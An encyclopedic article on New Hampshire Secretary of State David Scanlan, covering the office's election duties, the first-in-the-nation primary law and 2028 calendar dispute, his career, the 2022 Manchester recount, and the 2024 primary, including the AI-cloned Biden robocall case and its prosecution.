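# David Scanlan, New Hampshire election official and Secretary of State from 2022 to 2026

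## What the Secretary of State does and how the office runs the presidential primary

David Scanlan, a New Hampshire Republican, became Secretary of State in January 2022 after about two decades as deputy. The Secretary of State is in charge of the state's elections and official records. Scanlan lost the office on 2 December 2026, when the state legislature, the General Court, elected the Democrat Carleigh Beriont by 246 votes to 154, according to Matherly (2026), in *Democrats elect Carleigh Beriont as N.H. Secretary of State, ousting Scanlan*.

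The Secretary of State draws national attention mostly for setting the date of New Hampshire's presidential primary, which state law requires to be held before any similar election in another state. *Secretary Scanlan seeks reelection amid new Democrat majority* (Rogers, 2026) describes overseeing voting, including setting that date, as the office's most prominent role.

### How the legislature chooses the Secretary

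According to the website of the New Hampshire Secretary of State, the position dates from 1680, when New Hampshire was a royal province. The state constitution kept it a century later. Under Article 67, which Justia's *Secretary, Treasurer, etc* reproduces, senators and representatives choose the Secretary "by joint ballot" while "assembled in one room", without the governor or the voters taking part. The House has 400 seats and the Senate 24, and all votes count equally in a joint ballot, so a party with a comfortable House majority can fill the post if its members agree on a candidate. Legislators vote every two years, in the December after a state general election, so a Secretary can lose the job within weeks of a swing in the House.

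The state constitution assigns the Secretary few duties. The Secretary keeps the state's records and attends the governor, the legislature and the Executive Council, an elected body that shares executive power with the governor. The Secretary must also post a bond, appoint a deputy and answer for that deputy's conduct. If the Secretary dies, leaves or cannot serve, the deputy exercises all the powers of the office until a successor takes office. The Secretary is also third in line to act as governor, behind the Senate president and the House speaker.

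Besides its elections division, the office has divisions that register businesses, regulate securities, keep vital records (births, marriages and deaths) and run the state archives. It also handles the paperwork for notaries, lobbyists, athlete agents, and hawkers and peddlers.

### Who decides what in an election

The General Court writes the election laws, including the rules on who may register and what proof they must bring, and the Secretary administers those laws. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Provisions*, the opening chapter of the election laws, calls the Secretary the "chief election officer for the state", a title that suggests more authority than the job carries. The same chapter's definition of "election officer" lists only local officials: moderators, who preside at the polling places; town and city clerks; selectmen, who govern the towns; and the supervisors of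 the checklist, who register voters.

The attorney general is a second check on the Secretary, who needs the attorney general's approval for the official election manual and for the political calendar, a list of legal deadlines. The attorney general also handles most enforcement. Moderators must report a range of election offences to the attorney general, who can ask a court to fine people who campaign inside a polling place.

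Towns and cities choose whether to use a ballot-counting machine, subject to approval by the ballot law commission, a state body that also hears recount appeals. Towns that want to use electronic poll books, which replace the paper list at check-in, need the Secretary's approval instead.

New Hampshire law recognises a political party if it won at least 4 percent of the vote for governor or US senator at the last state general election. The national parties set their own calendars and decide how many convention delegates each state gets, but they do not print ballots or open polling places for New Hampshire's primary.

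### From the date to the recount

The date of the primary is governed by section 653:9 of New Hampshire's Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA), published by the New Hampshire General Court as *Presidential Primary Election*. The primary takes place on the second Tuesday in March, when many towns hold their annual meetings, or on "a date selected by the secretary of state" at least seven days before any other state holds a similar election, whichever is earlier. It can be held in the presidential election year or the year before. The law's stated purpose is "to protect the tradition of the New Hampshire first-in-the-nation presidential ...".

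So the Secretary must hold the primary by a certain date but can choose a much earlier one. The statute also sets no deadline for announcing the date, so a Secretary can wait until every other state has committed to its own. When the New Hampshire Secretary of State's office updated its guide for candidates, *New Hampshire Presidential Primary* (2023), in July 2023, it had still not set the date or the filing period for the following year's primary.

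The word "similar" also leaves room for judgment. The election laws define an election as a direct vote and expressly exclude caucuses, which are party meetings, so Iowa could hold caucuses ahead of New Hampshire for decades without triggering the statute. But the definition covers votes under New Hampshire's own laws, so the Secretary makes the initial decision about whether another state's contest is similar enough to one.

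Under the filing law published by the New Hampshire General Court, candidates next file between the first Monday and the third Friday in November, unless the Secretary announces a different period. They swear, under penalties of perjury, that they meet the constitutional qualifications for president. They also declare that they are registered members of the party or recognised candidates in it, and they pay $1,000. Candidates who prove they are too poor to pay can instead submit petitions from ten registered party voters in each of the state's ten counties. The Secretary's ruling on whether a declaration's paperwork is in order is final. These sections of the law do not give party committees a veto over candidates' names.

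The state then prints the ballots and pays for them. The New Hampshire General Court's *Preparation of Voting Materials* requires paper ballots for all elections, a rule legislators adopted in 2006 to make recounts easier. Each party has its own ballot in its own colour, with a single column of presidential candidates. The order of names varies from ballot to ballot so that each candidate appears about equally often in each position. The Secretary decides how many ballots each town needs and must get them to the clerks by the Tuesday before the primary. Each clerk opens the package in front of at least one other voter, checks the contents and seals it again.

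Local officials, many of whom run only a few elections a year, rely on the office for instructions. The law requires the office to give every moderator, clerk and board of selectmen a free manual in "nontechnical language" before each state general election. An official or candidate who acts by the dates in the office's political calendar has legally acted on time, so a misprint in it should not keep a candidate off the ballot. The Secretary also supplies notices about voter identification and, at least once a year, updated instructions for electronic poll books. Tracy (2023) reported in *Scanlan Offers Primer on FITN Primary* that Scanlan briefed local and national journalists in October 2023 on what happens in the state's 308 voting precincts before, during and after the vote.

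On polling day the moderator is in charge. Under the election-procedure law published by the New Hampshire General Court, the moderator starts processing absentee ballots at 1 p.m. unless the moderator has posted another time. The moderator announces each absentee voter's name, or a number if the voter's address is protected, and the ballot can then be challenged. The moderator decides whether a challenge is well founded. Nobody may count absentee ballots before the polls close. The count then takes place in public and continues without a break until it is complete. The Secretary of State's office has little part in the local count, though the Secretary or the attorney general may appoint someone to help with the return forms.

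Every presidential ballot has one blank space below the printed names where a voter can write in someone else. These write-in votes can win delegates. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Write-In Vote*, the Secretary must notify any write-in candidate who reaches 10 percent of the party's total vote, and that person then selects delegates like any other candidate. A candidate can therefore win without filing or paying a fee.

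The Secretary receives the returns and must "examine, record and total" them under the New Hampshire General Court's *Canvass; Publication*. The Secretary then allocates the convention delegates using a formula in the New Hampshire General Court's *Apportionment of Delegates; Notice*. Each candidate gets delegates in proportion to their share of the party vote, rounded to the nearest whole number. Candidates with less than 10 percent of the vote get none, and any leftover delegates go to the winner.

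Suppose a party has 20 delegates and four candidates take 48, 30, 13 and 9 percent of the vote. The first three earn 9.6, 6 and 2.6 delegates, which round to 10, 6 and 3. The fourth would have earned 1.8 but misses the threshold. The remaining delegate goes to the winner, who ends with 11.

That fourth candidate could still ask for a recount. The New Hampshire General Court's *Post-Election Procedure* allows a recount request from anyone who gets at least 9 percent of the vote in a presidential primary, just under the threshold for winning delegates. The application is due by the Friday after the vote. The fee rises with the gap between the candidates, from $500 when it is under 1 percent to $2,000 when it is between 2 and 3 percent. If the gap is more than 3 percent, the candidate must also agree to cover any additional cost. The Secretary's staff inspect every ballot by eye in Concord,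 the state capital, and may not use a machine. Candidates or their representatives can protest individual ballots. The Secretary rules on each protest, and a dissatisfied candidate can appeal to the ballot law commission.

### The 2028 calendar against the statute

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which sets the Democratic Party's own calendar of presidential contests, voted on 15 August 2026 to put South Carolina first in 2028 (Quarshie, *DNC gives South Carolina the first spot in 2028 primary schedule*, 2026). Under the proposal before the committee, South Carolina would vote on 22 January, Nevada on 1 February and New Hampshire third, on 8 February (ABC News, *DNC set to finalize controversial 2028 primary calendar*, 2026). New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia would follow at weekly intervals.

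If South Carolina votes on Saturday 22 January 2028, New Hampshire cannot lawfully hold its primary on 8 February. The last lawful day would be Saturday 15 January, seven days before South Carolina's vote, because the election laws count weekends and leave out the day from which the count starts.

Before 2007, the Secretary could not have picked a Saturday for the primary, because the statute called for "a Tuesday selected by the secretary of state". Legislators replaced "Tuesday" with "date" in *Chapter 212* of the 2007 laws. The petition form for candidates who cannot pay the fee is still worded for a Tuesday primary. If New Hampshire keeps to the custom of voting on a Tuesday, the latest date it could choose is 11 January 2028, exactly four weeks before the date in the DNC's calendar. The following Tuesday, 18 January, is too late because it is only four days before South Carolina's primary.

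With that date, the ordinary deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Candidates file, unless the Secretary sets another period | 1 to 19 November 2027 |
| Candidates submit their lists of delegates | by 10 December 2027 |
| Clerks receive the ballots | by 4 January 2028 |
| Voters go to the polls | 11 January 2028 |
| Candidates apply for a recount | by 14 January 2028 |
| The Secretary begins any recount | by 19 January 2028 |

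This assumes that South Carolina keeps its current place in the primary calendar. The statute protects New Hampshire against "any other state" and does not distinguish between parties, so an early Republican primary elsewhere would also move New Hampshire's date earlier. In that case, the Secretary could set the primary for December 2027. Beriont, whose two-year term covers the whole period, will choose the date.

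### Why the DNC cannot simply move the primary

New Hampshire's presidential primary is a state election. A state law, RSA 653:9, sets its timing, the state pays for the ballots, and local officials count them. The Democratic National Committee has no authority over these state and local officials, and a Secretary of State who followed the party's calendar would break the law. Only the General Court, the state legislature, can change that law.

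The party, however, controls the convention. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Delegates to National Party Conventions*, voters choose the delegates "to which the state is entitled", but the party decides how many that is. Even if the Secretary applies the formula correctly and sends every candidate a letter, the convention can still refuse to seat the delegates. In *Democratic Party v. Wisconsin* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could keep its open primary but could not force the national party to seat delegates chosen in breach of party rules.

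A party can also pressure its candidates. In 2024, President Joe Biden stayed off the ballot because New Hampshire voted before the DNC's official first state.

### Who should vote first

The DNC's primary order gives priority to Black and Latino voters, as Javaid (2026) reported in *Democrats approve new primary election calendar, putting South Carolina first*. The party argues that this order better reflects the country's racial diversity, according to Boggs (2026) in *Democrats keep South Carolina first, emphasizing diversity in early primaries*. New Hampshire is overwhelmingly white. The party also has an electoral motive. Biden won Hispanic voters by 25 points in 2020, but Kamala Harris won them by only 3 in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited by ABC News. Nevada, which votes second, is a battleground state with many Latino voters. Quarshie reports growing concern,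 separate from New Hampshire's objections, that the schedule may put a progressive candidate at a disadvantage.

New Hampshire's leaders answer by citing the statute and the tradition behind it. Catalini and Barrow (2026) reported in *Democrats' approve 2028 presidential calendar that puts South Carolina in lead spot* that state party officials criticised the calendar before the vote, and that the state's political leaders vowed afterwards to hold the first primary anyway. Defenders of the primary have long made a better argument as well, that a small state with a low filing fee lets a little-known candidate compete by meeting voters in person, without first raising large sums for television advertising.

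Only the second argument addresses the DNC's. The statute binds the Secretary, but it gives a Democrat in Nevada no reason to think New Hampshire deserves to go first, and the legislature that wrote it could repeal it. The small-state argument does offer a reason, but it supports a small state going first, not New Hampshire in particular. Democrats won both chambers of the General Court in November 2026, so they now have the votes to bring state law into line with their national party, but their leaders in the state have promised not to.

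## Legislator, deputy and successor to Bill Gardner, 1984 to 2022

Scanlan graduated from West Virginia University in 1978, according to Ballotpedia's profile, *David Scanlan*, and worked as a licensed forester before he entered politics.

### In the House

In November 1984 Scanlan won a House seat in Grafton 11, a district in Grafton County. He finished first with 2,530 votes as the nominee of both major parties, according to *1984 State Representative General Election*, a page in New Hampshire Public Radio's elections database. The database's page on his career, *David M. Scanlan*, also lists him in a Democratic primary in every election from 1986 to 2000 and in a Libertarian primary in 1992, most likely because voters wrote in his name.

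Scanlan served about 16 years in the House with a two-year gap, though biographies tend to give him 18 unbroken years. Grafton 11 had two seats by 1996, when he came third in the Republican primary with 264 votes, 30 short of a nomination (NHPR's *1996 State Representative Republican Primary*). He finished fifth that November with 177 votes, presumably write-ins (NHPR's *1996 State Representative General Election*). He regained a seat in 1998, finishing first with 1,032 votes to 556 for the runner-up (NHPR's *1998 State Representative General Election*), and won again in 2000.

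After the 2000 election, Majority Leader Gene Chandler became speaker, and Scanlan succeeded him as majority leader. Scanlan held the post until 2002. Accounts of his career include this post but almost nothing about his committees or the bills he sponsored, so it is hard to tell what he cared about as a legislator.

### Deputy to Gardner

Scanlan became deputy in 2002, according to the New Hampshire Department of State's *Manual for the General Court* (2005). Robert Ambrose, who had been deputy before Scanlan's immediate predecessor, still worked in the office with the title of senior deputy. But the constitution has allowed only one deputy since 1793, and the manual lists Scanlan in that post, so he was next in line.

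Scanlan told New Hampshire Bulletin in a December 2022 interview that he had helped oversee ten state elections and five presidential primaries as deputy (*In secretary of state election, a contest between experience and reform*). He singled out 2020, when he and Gardner obtained emergency authority to let virtually anyone worried about catching COVID-19 vote absentee.

Much of the job was less visible. In September 2012, for instance, Scanlan told a reporter that Bing Judd, a Coos County commissioner, had lost his seat by 597 votes to 592. NHPR's *By Tiny Margin Coos Commissioner Judd Loses Seat* (2012) treated the result as provisional because Judd wanted a recount. Recounts are common in New Hampshire, and Scanlan worked on many of them.

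Scanlan and Gardner also helped lawmakers work on Senate Bill 418, which set up a form of provisional ballot for people who arrive at the polls without the proper documents. AP reported that the two men drew criticism for backing Republican bills to tighten voter registration, and that they spoke out against the election bill that President Joe Biden and Democrats in Congress were promoting. Scanlan described the office as nonpartisan, but he was already associated with one side of the debate over voting rules before he took charge.

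Gardner, a Democrat, nearly lost the office in December 2018. Democrats had just won the legislature, and Colin Van Ostern, a former Democratic nominee for governor, ran against him. Gardner led the first ballot by 208 votes to 207 but was one short of a majority. He won the second by 209 to 205, according to NHPR's *Bill Gardner Hangs On As N.H. Secretary Of State*. Valley News (2018) reported that many Democrats resented his seat on President Donald Trump's voter fraud commission and his support for two bills on voter eligibility. Scanlan had a stake in the contest because the Secretary appoints the deputy and Van Ostern promised to modernise the office, but neither outlet described him as playing any part in it.

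His role in the Windham audit is almost as unclear. In November 2020, a hand recount of a state House race in Windham differed unusually widely from the machine count, though the same candidates won. The state held 16 recounts after that election, covering about 168,000 ballots, and the New Hampshire Secretary of State's office found an abnormal discrepancy only in Windham. Auditors began work in May 2021. The New Hampshire Secretary of State's *SB43 Forensic Audit Report* attributed the discrepancy mainly to folds through the vote targets on some absentee ballots, which a scanner can mistake for marks.

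As deputy, Scanlan told NHPR that the office was about to run a test with two vendors, part of a study of whether high-speed scanners could help with post-election audits. A new state law required the study. As Secretary, he and the attorney general appointed a monitor for Windham's primary in September 2022. In *State Primary Monitor Report*, the monitor, Van Loan, traced the grounds for the appointment to a letter that Gardner and the attorney general had signed on 7 January 2022, three days before Gardner left office.

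### The succession

Gardner announced his retirement on 3 January 2022, with a year of his term left. He was 73 and had been Secretary for 45 years, longer than anyone else in the country. He said neither his health nor politics had played a role and that he was leaving at a "smooth time" between election cycles. He said Scanlan would serve out the term and had earned his "utmost respect and confidence", Tracy reported.

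Rebecca McWilliams, a Democratic state representative from Concord, objected that choosing a Secretary was the legislature's job and that Gardner had no authority to name a successor. Attorney General John Formella had already addressed this in an opinion on 6 January. His office reasoned that a Secretary who has resigned cannot serve, so the deputy takes over under Article 69 of the state constitution. West (2022) reported that the office cited letters from earlier attorneys general who had read the article the same way.

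Formella had the stronger legal argument, but McWilliams had a point about the practical effect. By leaving mid-term, Gardner effectively chose who would run the 2022 elections and then go before the legislature as the incumbent.

House Speaker Sherman Packard swore Scanlan in on 10 January. Formella's office called the position "Acting Secretary of State". Scanlan, then 65, promised continuity and said he had not attended a partisan event since becoming deputy.

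That June he chose Erin Hennessey, a Republican state senator from Littleton, as his deputy. She resigned from the Senate and took the oath a few hours later. According to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Former N.H. state senator Erin Hennessey sworn in*, Scanlan said he picked her for her experience as a lawmaker and as a certified public accountant, which would help keep the department's finances in order.

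In February 2022, weeks after Scanlan took office, activists who did not believe the 2020 results demanded full or partial audits of that election, and he defended the state's procedures, as Concord Monitor's *New Hampshire considers bills to audit 2020 election results* (2022) recounts. He then set up a Special Committee on Voter Confidence to hear residents' concerns and recommend changes. He reasoned that the office would build more trust by talking to its critics than by shutting them out. Gardner had defended joining Trump's commission similarly, saying that he knew of no fraud in New Hampshire and wanted to convince the other members.

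Democrats disliked the idea the second time too. Scanlan had included a committee member who had made false claims of fraud in 2020, and Melanie Levesque, a former Democratic state senator, told lawmakers that the committee would end up advancing the conspiracy theories that had damaged confidence in elections. She thought the office should instead be open about how elections work and get more people to help run them.

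### The Manchester recount

The midterm election of 8 November 2022 left the House almost evenly split. One close race was in Hillsborough 16, which covers Ward 6 in Manchester, the state's largest city. Larry Gagne, the Republican incumbent, finished 23 votes ahead of the Democrat Maxine Mosley on election night. In a recount on 14 November, Mosley gained two votes and Gagne lost 22, which gave her the seat by a single vote, according to NHPR's *Recount flips N.H. House seat to Democrats, trimming GOP margin* (2022).

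Republicans suspected a mistake, since candidates rarely lose votes in a recount, let alone 22. Scanlan also found the numbers unusual, NHJournal reported. His office then compared the number of ballots in the recount with a revised return from the ward. About 25 ballots seemed to be missing from the recount, enough to explain the swing if nearly all of them were for Gagne.

Scanlan announced that the recount would resume on 21 November. He also reported that a recount in Brentwood seemed to have left out 27 absentee ballots, in a race that the Democrat Eric Turer had won by 15 votes, according to NHPR's *Ballot counting will continue for two NH House seats* (2022). Turer kept that seat.

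Mosley and Donna Soucy, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, went to court to stop the Manchester count. They asked for an expedited hearing in their *Verified Complaint and Request for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctive Relief* (Mosley and Soucy, 2022). Democrats argued that Scanlan had announced a winner and had no legal power to start a second recount days later. Scanlan replied that he was "continuing" the first one (NHPR, 2022).

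The word mattered because Scanlan controlled a recount while it was under way, but once it had ended, a losing candidate could only appeal to the ballot law commission. The Democrats' concern was reasonable, because a Secretary who can reopen a recount after declaring the result could, in principle, keep recounting until the preferred candidate wins.

On 22 November Judge Amy Ignatius refused to block the count. She went further than Scanlan had proposed by ordering a second recount of every ballot in the race, not just the missing ones. According to *Objection and Reservation of Rights* (Christie, 2022), a letter to Scanlan from Mosley's lawyer, her order also required full transparency and the same rules as the first recount.

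*Recount Flip Reverts Back to GOP in Court-Ordered Count* (2022) reports that counting had begun by 1 p.m. that day and finished at about 7 p.m. Gagne won by 26 votes, according to Granite Memo.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Election night, 8 November | Gagne by 23 |
| First recount, 14 November | Mosley by 1 |
| Court-ordered recount, 22 November | Gagne by 26 |

The last count came within three votes of the election-night margin, which is strong evidence that the first recount was wrong and that Scanlan was right to doubt it. It also means that his office had declared the wrong winner. Mosley appealed to the ballot law commission the next day, but her lawyer withdrew the appeal by email on 28 November (Christie, 2022, *Maxine Mosley withdrawal of appeal*). Gagne's win gave Republicans a House majority of 201 to 198, with one race tied.

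### The vote of 7 December 2022

Levesque had entered the race for Secretary in November, after failing to win back her old Senate seat. She had chaired the Senate's election law committee in 2019 and 2020, and said that talking to other states' Secretaries had shown her how far New Hampshire lagged. She wanted new ballot-counting machines, online voter registration, and automatic voter registration when residents registered their vehicles. She also wanted New Hampshire to join the Electronic Registration Information Center, through which 33 states were comparing their records to find duplicate voters.

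Scanlan ran on his experience and his first ten months in charge, citing an upgraded business database, a search for a vendor to replace the voter database, a campaign against investment scams, and voting information in languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. "I will run on that record any day of the week!" he wrote in an email quoted in NHPR's *Former N.H. Senate Election Law chair to challenge incumbent Secretary of State*.

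Both candidates said they would modernise the office, but they differed more sharply over how political a Secretary should be. Levesque said she would lobby against laws that made voting harder and leave the state's Department of Justice to defend them in court, though she would still carry them out. Scanlan said a Secretary should follow the legislature's wishes and speak up only if a bill would interfere with running an election. He said he had no legislative priorities of his own. His work on Senate Bill 418 makes that position look less neutral than it sounds, because helping to draft a disputed bill also influences the law, though less openly than campaigning against it.

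Just before the vote, Biden and the DNC announced a plan to take away New Hampshire's place at the front of the primary calendar, which complicated Levesque's candidacy because she was a Democrat. She and Scanlan both promised to hold the primary first anyway, and neither would say how they would persuade other states to go along. Most of the legislators who spoke to NHJournal (2022) thought the plan had helped Scanlan. Greg Moore, a conservative activist and State House veteran, put more weight on Scanlan's years with Gardner: "He learned at the feet of Yoda."

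Senator Lou D'Allesandro of Manchester, a Democrat who had once been Gardner's schoolteacher, nominated Scanlan, and Representative Peter Leishman, also a Democrat, seconded the nomination. When the recount came up in the debate, Soucy faulted Scanlan for ordering a second count, while Representative Valerie McDonnell, a Republican, said he had shown courage in protecting people's votes, according to Granite Memo's *David Scanlan reelected NH Secretary of State*. Soucy's complaint was much weaker by then, because a judge had ordered the full second count and it had favoured the same candidate as election night.

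Scanlan won by 237 votes to 175 in a secret ballot, with one write-in. There were 214 Republicans present across the two chambers, so at least 23 Democrats voted for him. Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 13 that day and could have elected him on a party-line vote, but the Democratic votes widened his margin to 62.

Lucas Meyer, who chaired the Democratic group 603 Forward, suggested on Twitter that the Democratic legislators who had defected should expect primary challengers in 2024. Ray Buckley, the state party's chairman, shared the message.

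This was the first time the legislature had chosen Scanlan for the job, though several reports called the result a re-election. He had gained the office by succession and held it for eleven months before winning a two-year term. Governor Chris Sununu, a Republican, said the state needed Scanlan's experience "now, more than ever" to defend the primary, the Concord Monitor reported.

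## The 2024 presidential primary and the fake Biden calls

Scanlan ran one presidential primary as Secretary, on 23 January 2024. The Democratic National Committee objected to the date, and President Biden kept his name off the ballot. Two days before the vote, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a robocall that imitated Biden's voice.

### A date ahead of South Carolina

At Biden's request, the DNC put South Carolina first in its 2024 calendar, on 3 February, and offered New Hampshire second place, shared with Nevada, on 6 February. To keep that place, New Hampshire had to drop its first-in-the-nation law and expand early voting. The Republicans who controlled the legislature and the governor's office refused.

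On 15 November 2023, after the candidates had filed, Scanlan announced that the primary would be held on 23 January 2024. The seven-day rule in state law excluded 30 January, so this was the latest date he could choose while keeping the custom of voting on a Tuesday. He could lawfully have chosen a much earlier date, further ahead of the DNC's calendar.

The DNC threatened not to seat the state's delegates at its convention. In early January 2024 one of its committees called the primary "meaningless" in a letter to the state party. Attorney General John Formella ordered the DNC to stop, saying such statements could break the state law against deterring voters with misleading information. Within weeks his office was investigating the fake Biden calls under the same law. Ramer reports in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that the DNC later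 dropped its threat.

### Trump's place on the ballot

Before he set the date, Scanlan had to decide whether Donald Trump could run. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment bars people from office if they swore to support the US Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Some lawyers argued that it disqualified Trump because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In August 2023 Bryant Messner, a lawyer whom Trump had endorsed for the US Senate in 2020, pressed Scanlan to look into the question. Scanlan asked Formella for advice. Trump supporters who had heard that Scanlan was about to remove their candidate from the ballot flooded Scanlan's office with calls.

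In September 2023 Scanlan announced that he would not use the Fourteenth Amendment's insurrection clause to keep Trump off the primary ballot. Trump's name would appear if he filed and paid the fee, like any other candidate. Scanlan found nothing in state law that let him reject a candidate under the clause, and nothing in the amendment suggesting that states should apply it when choosing convention delegates. He also warned of confusion and anger if some states listed Trump and others did not.

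One argument for letting Scanlan exclude Trump was that the oath candidates swear about their qualifications means little if nobody may check it. But a candidate's age or birthplace is usually a matter of record. To exclude Trump, Scanlan would have had to decide what counts as an insurrection and whether Trump had engaged in one, without a trial and with no statute to guide him.

John Anthony Castro, a little-known Republican candidate from Texas, sued to keep Trump off the ballot. Federal courts dismissed the case because Castro had not shown that Trump's candidacy harmed his own. In December 2023 Colorado's supreme court and Maine's Secretary of State ruled Trump ineligible. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Colorado ruling in *Trump v. Anderson* in March 2024, holding that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office. Scanlan had decided six months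 earlier, on narrower grounds, not to keep Trump off the ballot.

### The write-in campaign and the results

With Biden off the ballot, his supporters in New Hampshire asked Democrats to write in his name. They did not want him to lose the state to Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota who had filed and was campaigning there. A former chair of the state party was treasurer of the super PAC behind the effort, Granite for America. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.)

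Biden won the Democratic primary with about 79,000 write-in votes, or 64 percent. Phillips took just under 20 percent. Trump won the Republican primary with about 176,000 votes, or 54 percent, to about 140,000 for Nikki Haley, the former governor of South Carolina. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary and about 325,000 in the Republican one, a record for either party in New Hampshire.

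### Who made the calls, and how

The most detailed account of the calls is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services in the United States. FCC investigators obtained emails and texts from the people involved and interviewed Steve Kramer, the political consultant from New Orleans who arranged the calls.

On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used software from the company Eleven Labs to clone Biden's voice and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

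The voice said that Republicans were trying to get Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," it added. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. The voice then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and ended by saying that their votes would make a difference in November, "not this Tuesday".

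Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone in the United States from voting in November. The recording did not explicitly state otherwise, but the phrase "save your vote" implied that people could vote in only one of the two elections.

Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, choosing the number that would appear on people's phones. He took the number of the write-in campaign's treasurer from the super PAC's federal filings. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number and that he had picked the treasurer deliberately. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling recipients to call the same number if they wanted no more calls.

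He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday. At about 6:17, a man phoned the treasurer to ask about a political call he had just received from the treasurer's number. Ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers had come in by about eight o'clock. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 robocalls, the last at 7:12, through equipment belonging to a sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom carried some of them onto the phone network.

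That is the number of calls, but how many people heard the message is less certain. Scanlan (2024), in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, put it between 5,000 and 25,000. The low figure matches the number of people Kramer told investigators he had targeted, and the high figure matches his original order to Voice Broadcasting.

### The investigation and the fine

The treasurer reported the calls to the attorney general's office on Monday morning. Formella's office announced an investigation the same day in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024) and described the message as apparently artificial. Scanlan had heard about the calls on Sunday. According to *2025 NASS IDEAS Award Nomination* (Scanlan, 2025), his office's entry for a National Association of Secretaries of State prize, he called the message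 voter suppression in interviews with local, national and foreign media and assured people that their primary votes would count. Formella and Governor Sununu said the same. Because the primary was on Tuesday, hearing the same answer from all three within a day probably helped voters more than any later penalty.

On 6 February Formella's office named Life Corporation as the source of the calls and ordered it to stop breaking state election law. The FCC sent Lingo a similar demand the same day. Two days later the FCC confirmed that an existing federal limit on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covered voices generated by AI.

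Kramer had still not come forward. On the morning after the calls, he had texted the magician a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh", and told him nobody could trace a spoofed call. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. He had been working for the Phillips campaign to get its candidate on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, but he said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

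Formella announced criminal charges on 23 May 2024, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Kramer initially faced 26 charges, 13 of them felonies, and court records named 13 recipients, NHPR reported. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine at the same time and confirmed it in September. It set a base penalty of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because it considered the conduct so serious. The fine was based on the false caller ID, which would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo, which had faced a proposed $2 million fine, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

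### The trial

Kramer's trial opened in Belknap County Superior Court on 5 June 2025. He faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate.

The defence argued that there had been no real election to suppress. Ramer reported that Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, told jurors the DNC had attacked their primary by refusing to recognise it, and that the call was Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on that decision. Prosecutors had tried to keep this argument out of the trial, but Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because it was relevant to Kramer's motive and intent. She also accepted as fact that New Hampshire had held its primary as the law defines it, though jurors were free to disagree.

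The argument was weak under election law, because the primary is a state election whether or not the DNC seats the delegates. It was stronger on the question of intent, since a man who believed he was mocking a straw poll might not have been trying to stop anyone from voting in an election. The defence also had a respectable source for the idea, because the DNC had told its own members that the primary did not count.

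Reid also argued that Kramer could not have impersonated a candidate, because the message did not name Biden and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Reid said the message did not tell anyone not to vote either, but several of the first prosecution witnesses, who had received the call, disagreed. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer from Berlin, New Hampshire.

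Litterst reports in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* that on 10 June the defence called Scanlan as a witness and asked him about the DNC's response to the primary. He answered that the primary is "designed to elect delegates to go to the national convention", and that whether the national party accepts those delegates "is on them". Each side could use this answer, because he confirmed that the DNC might have ignored the result, but he treated the vote itself as a normal state election.

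Kramer testified the next day that he had no regrets and was confident he had broken no law, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI in campaigns. Prosecutors pointed out that he had invented a client's name in an email to one of the companies and had contacted the authorities only after the magician identified him. His silence until then is hard to reconcile with his stated aim, because the call could warn the public only if people learned it was fake.

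The jury acquitted him on all charges on 13 June, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A general verdict does not include the jury's reasons, so the jurors may have doubted his intent, or Biden's status as a candidate, without accepting that the primary was a sham.

### The civil judgment and the unpaid penalties

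The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared in the case, and a magistrate judge recommended a judgment against him in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). She found that he had violated the federal Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two New Hampshire statutes. His criminal acquittal did not prevent this finding, because a civil claim requires less proof.

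Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law. The magistrate tripled both sums because Kramer had acted knowingly, bringing the award to $7,500 each, or $22,500 in total. The district judge approved her report on 21 November 2025 after nobody objected. He also barred Kramer from running similar calls nationwide.

The ruling is weaker as law than the League of Women Voters suggested by calling it a critical precedent. Because Kramer did not appear, the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the magistrate assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act. A defendant who appeared in court could contest both the allegations and the right to sue.

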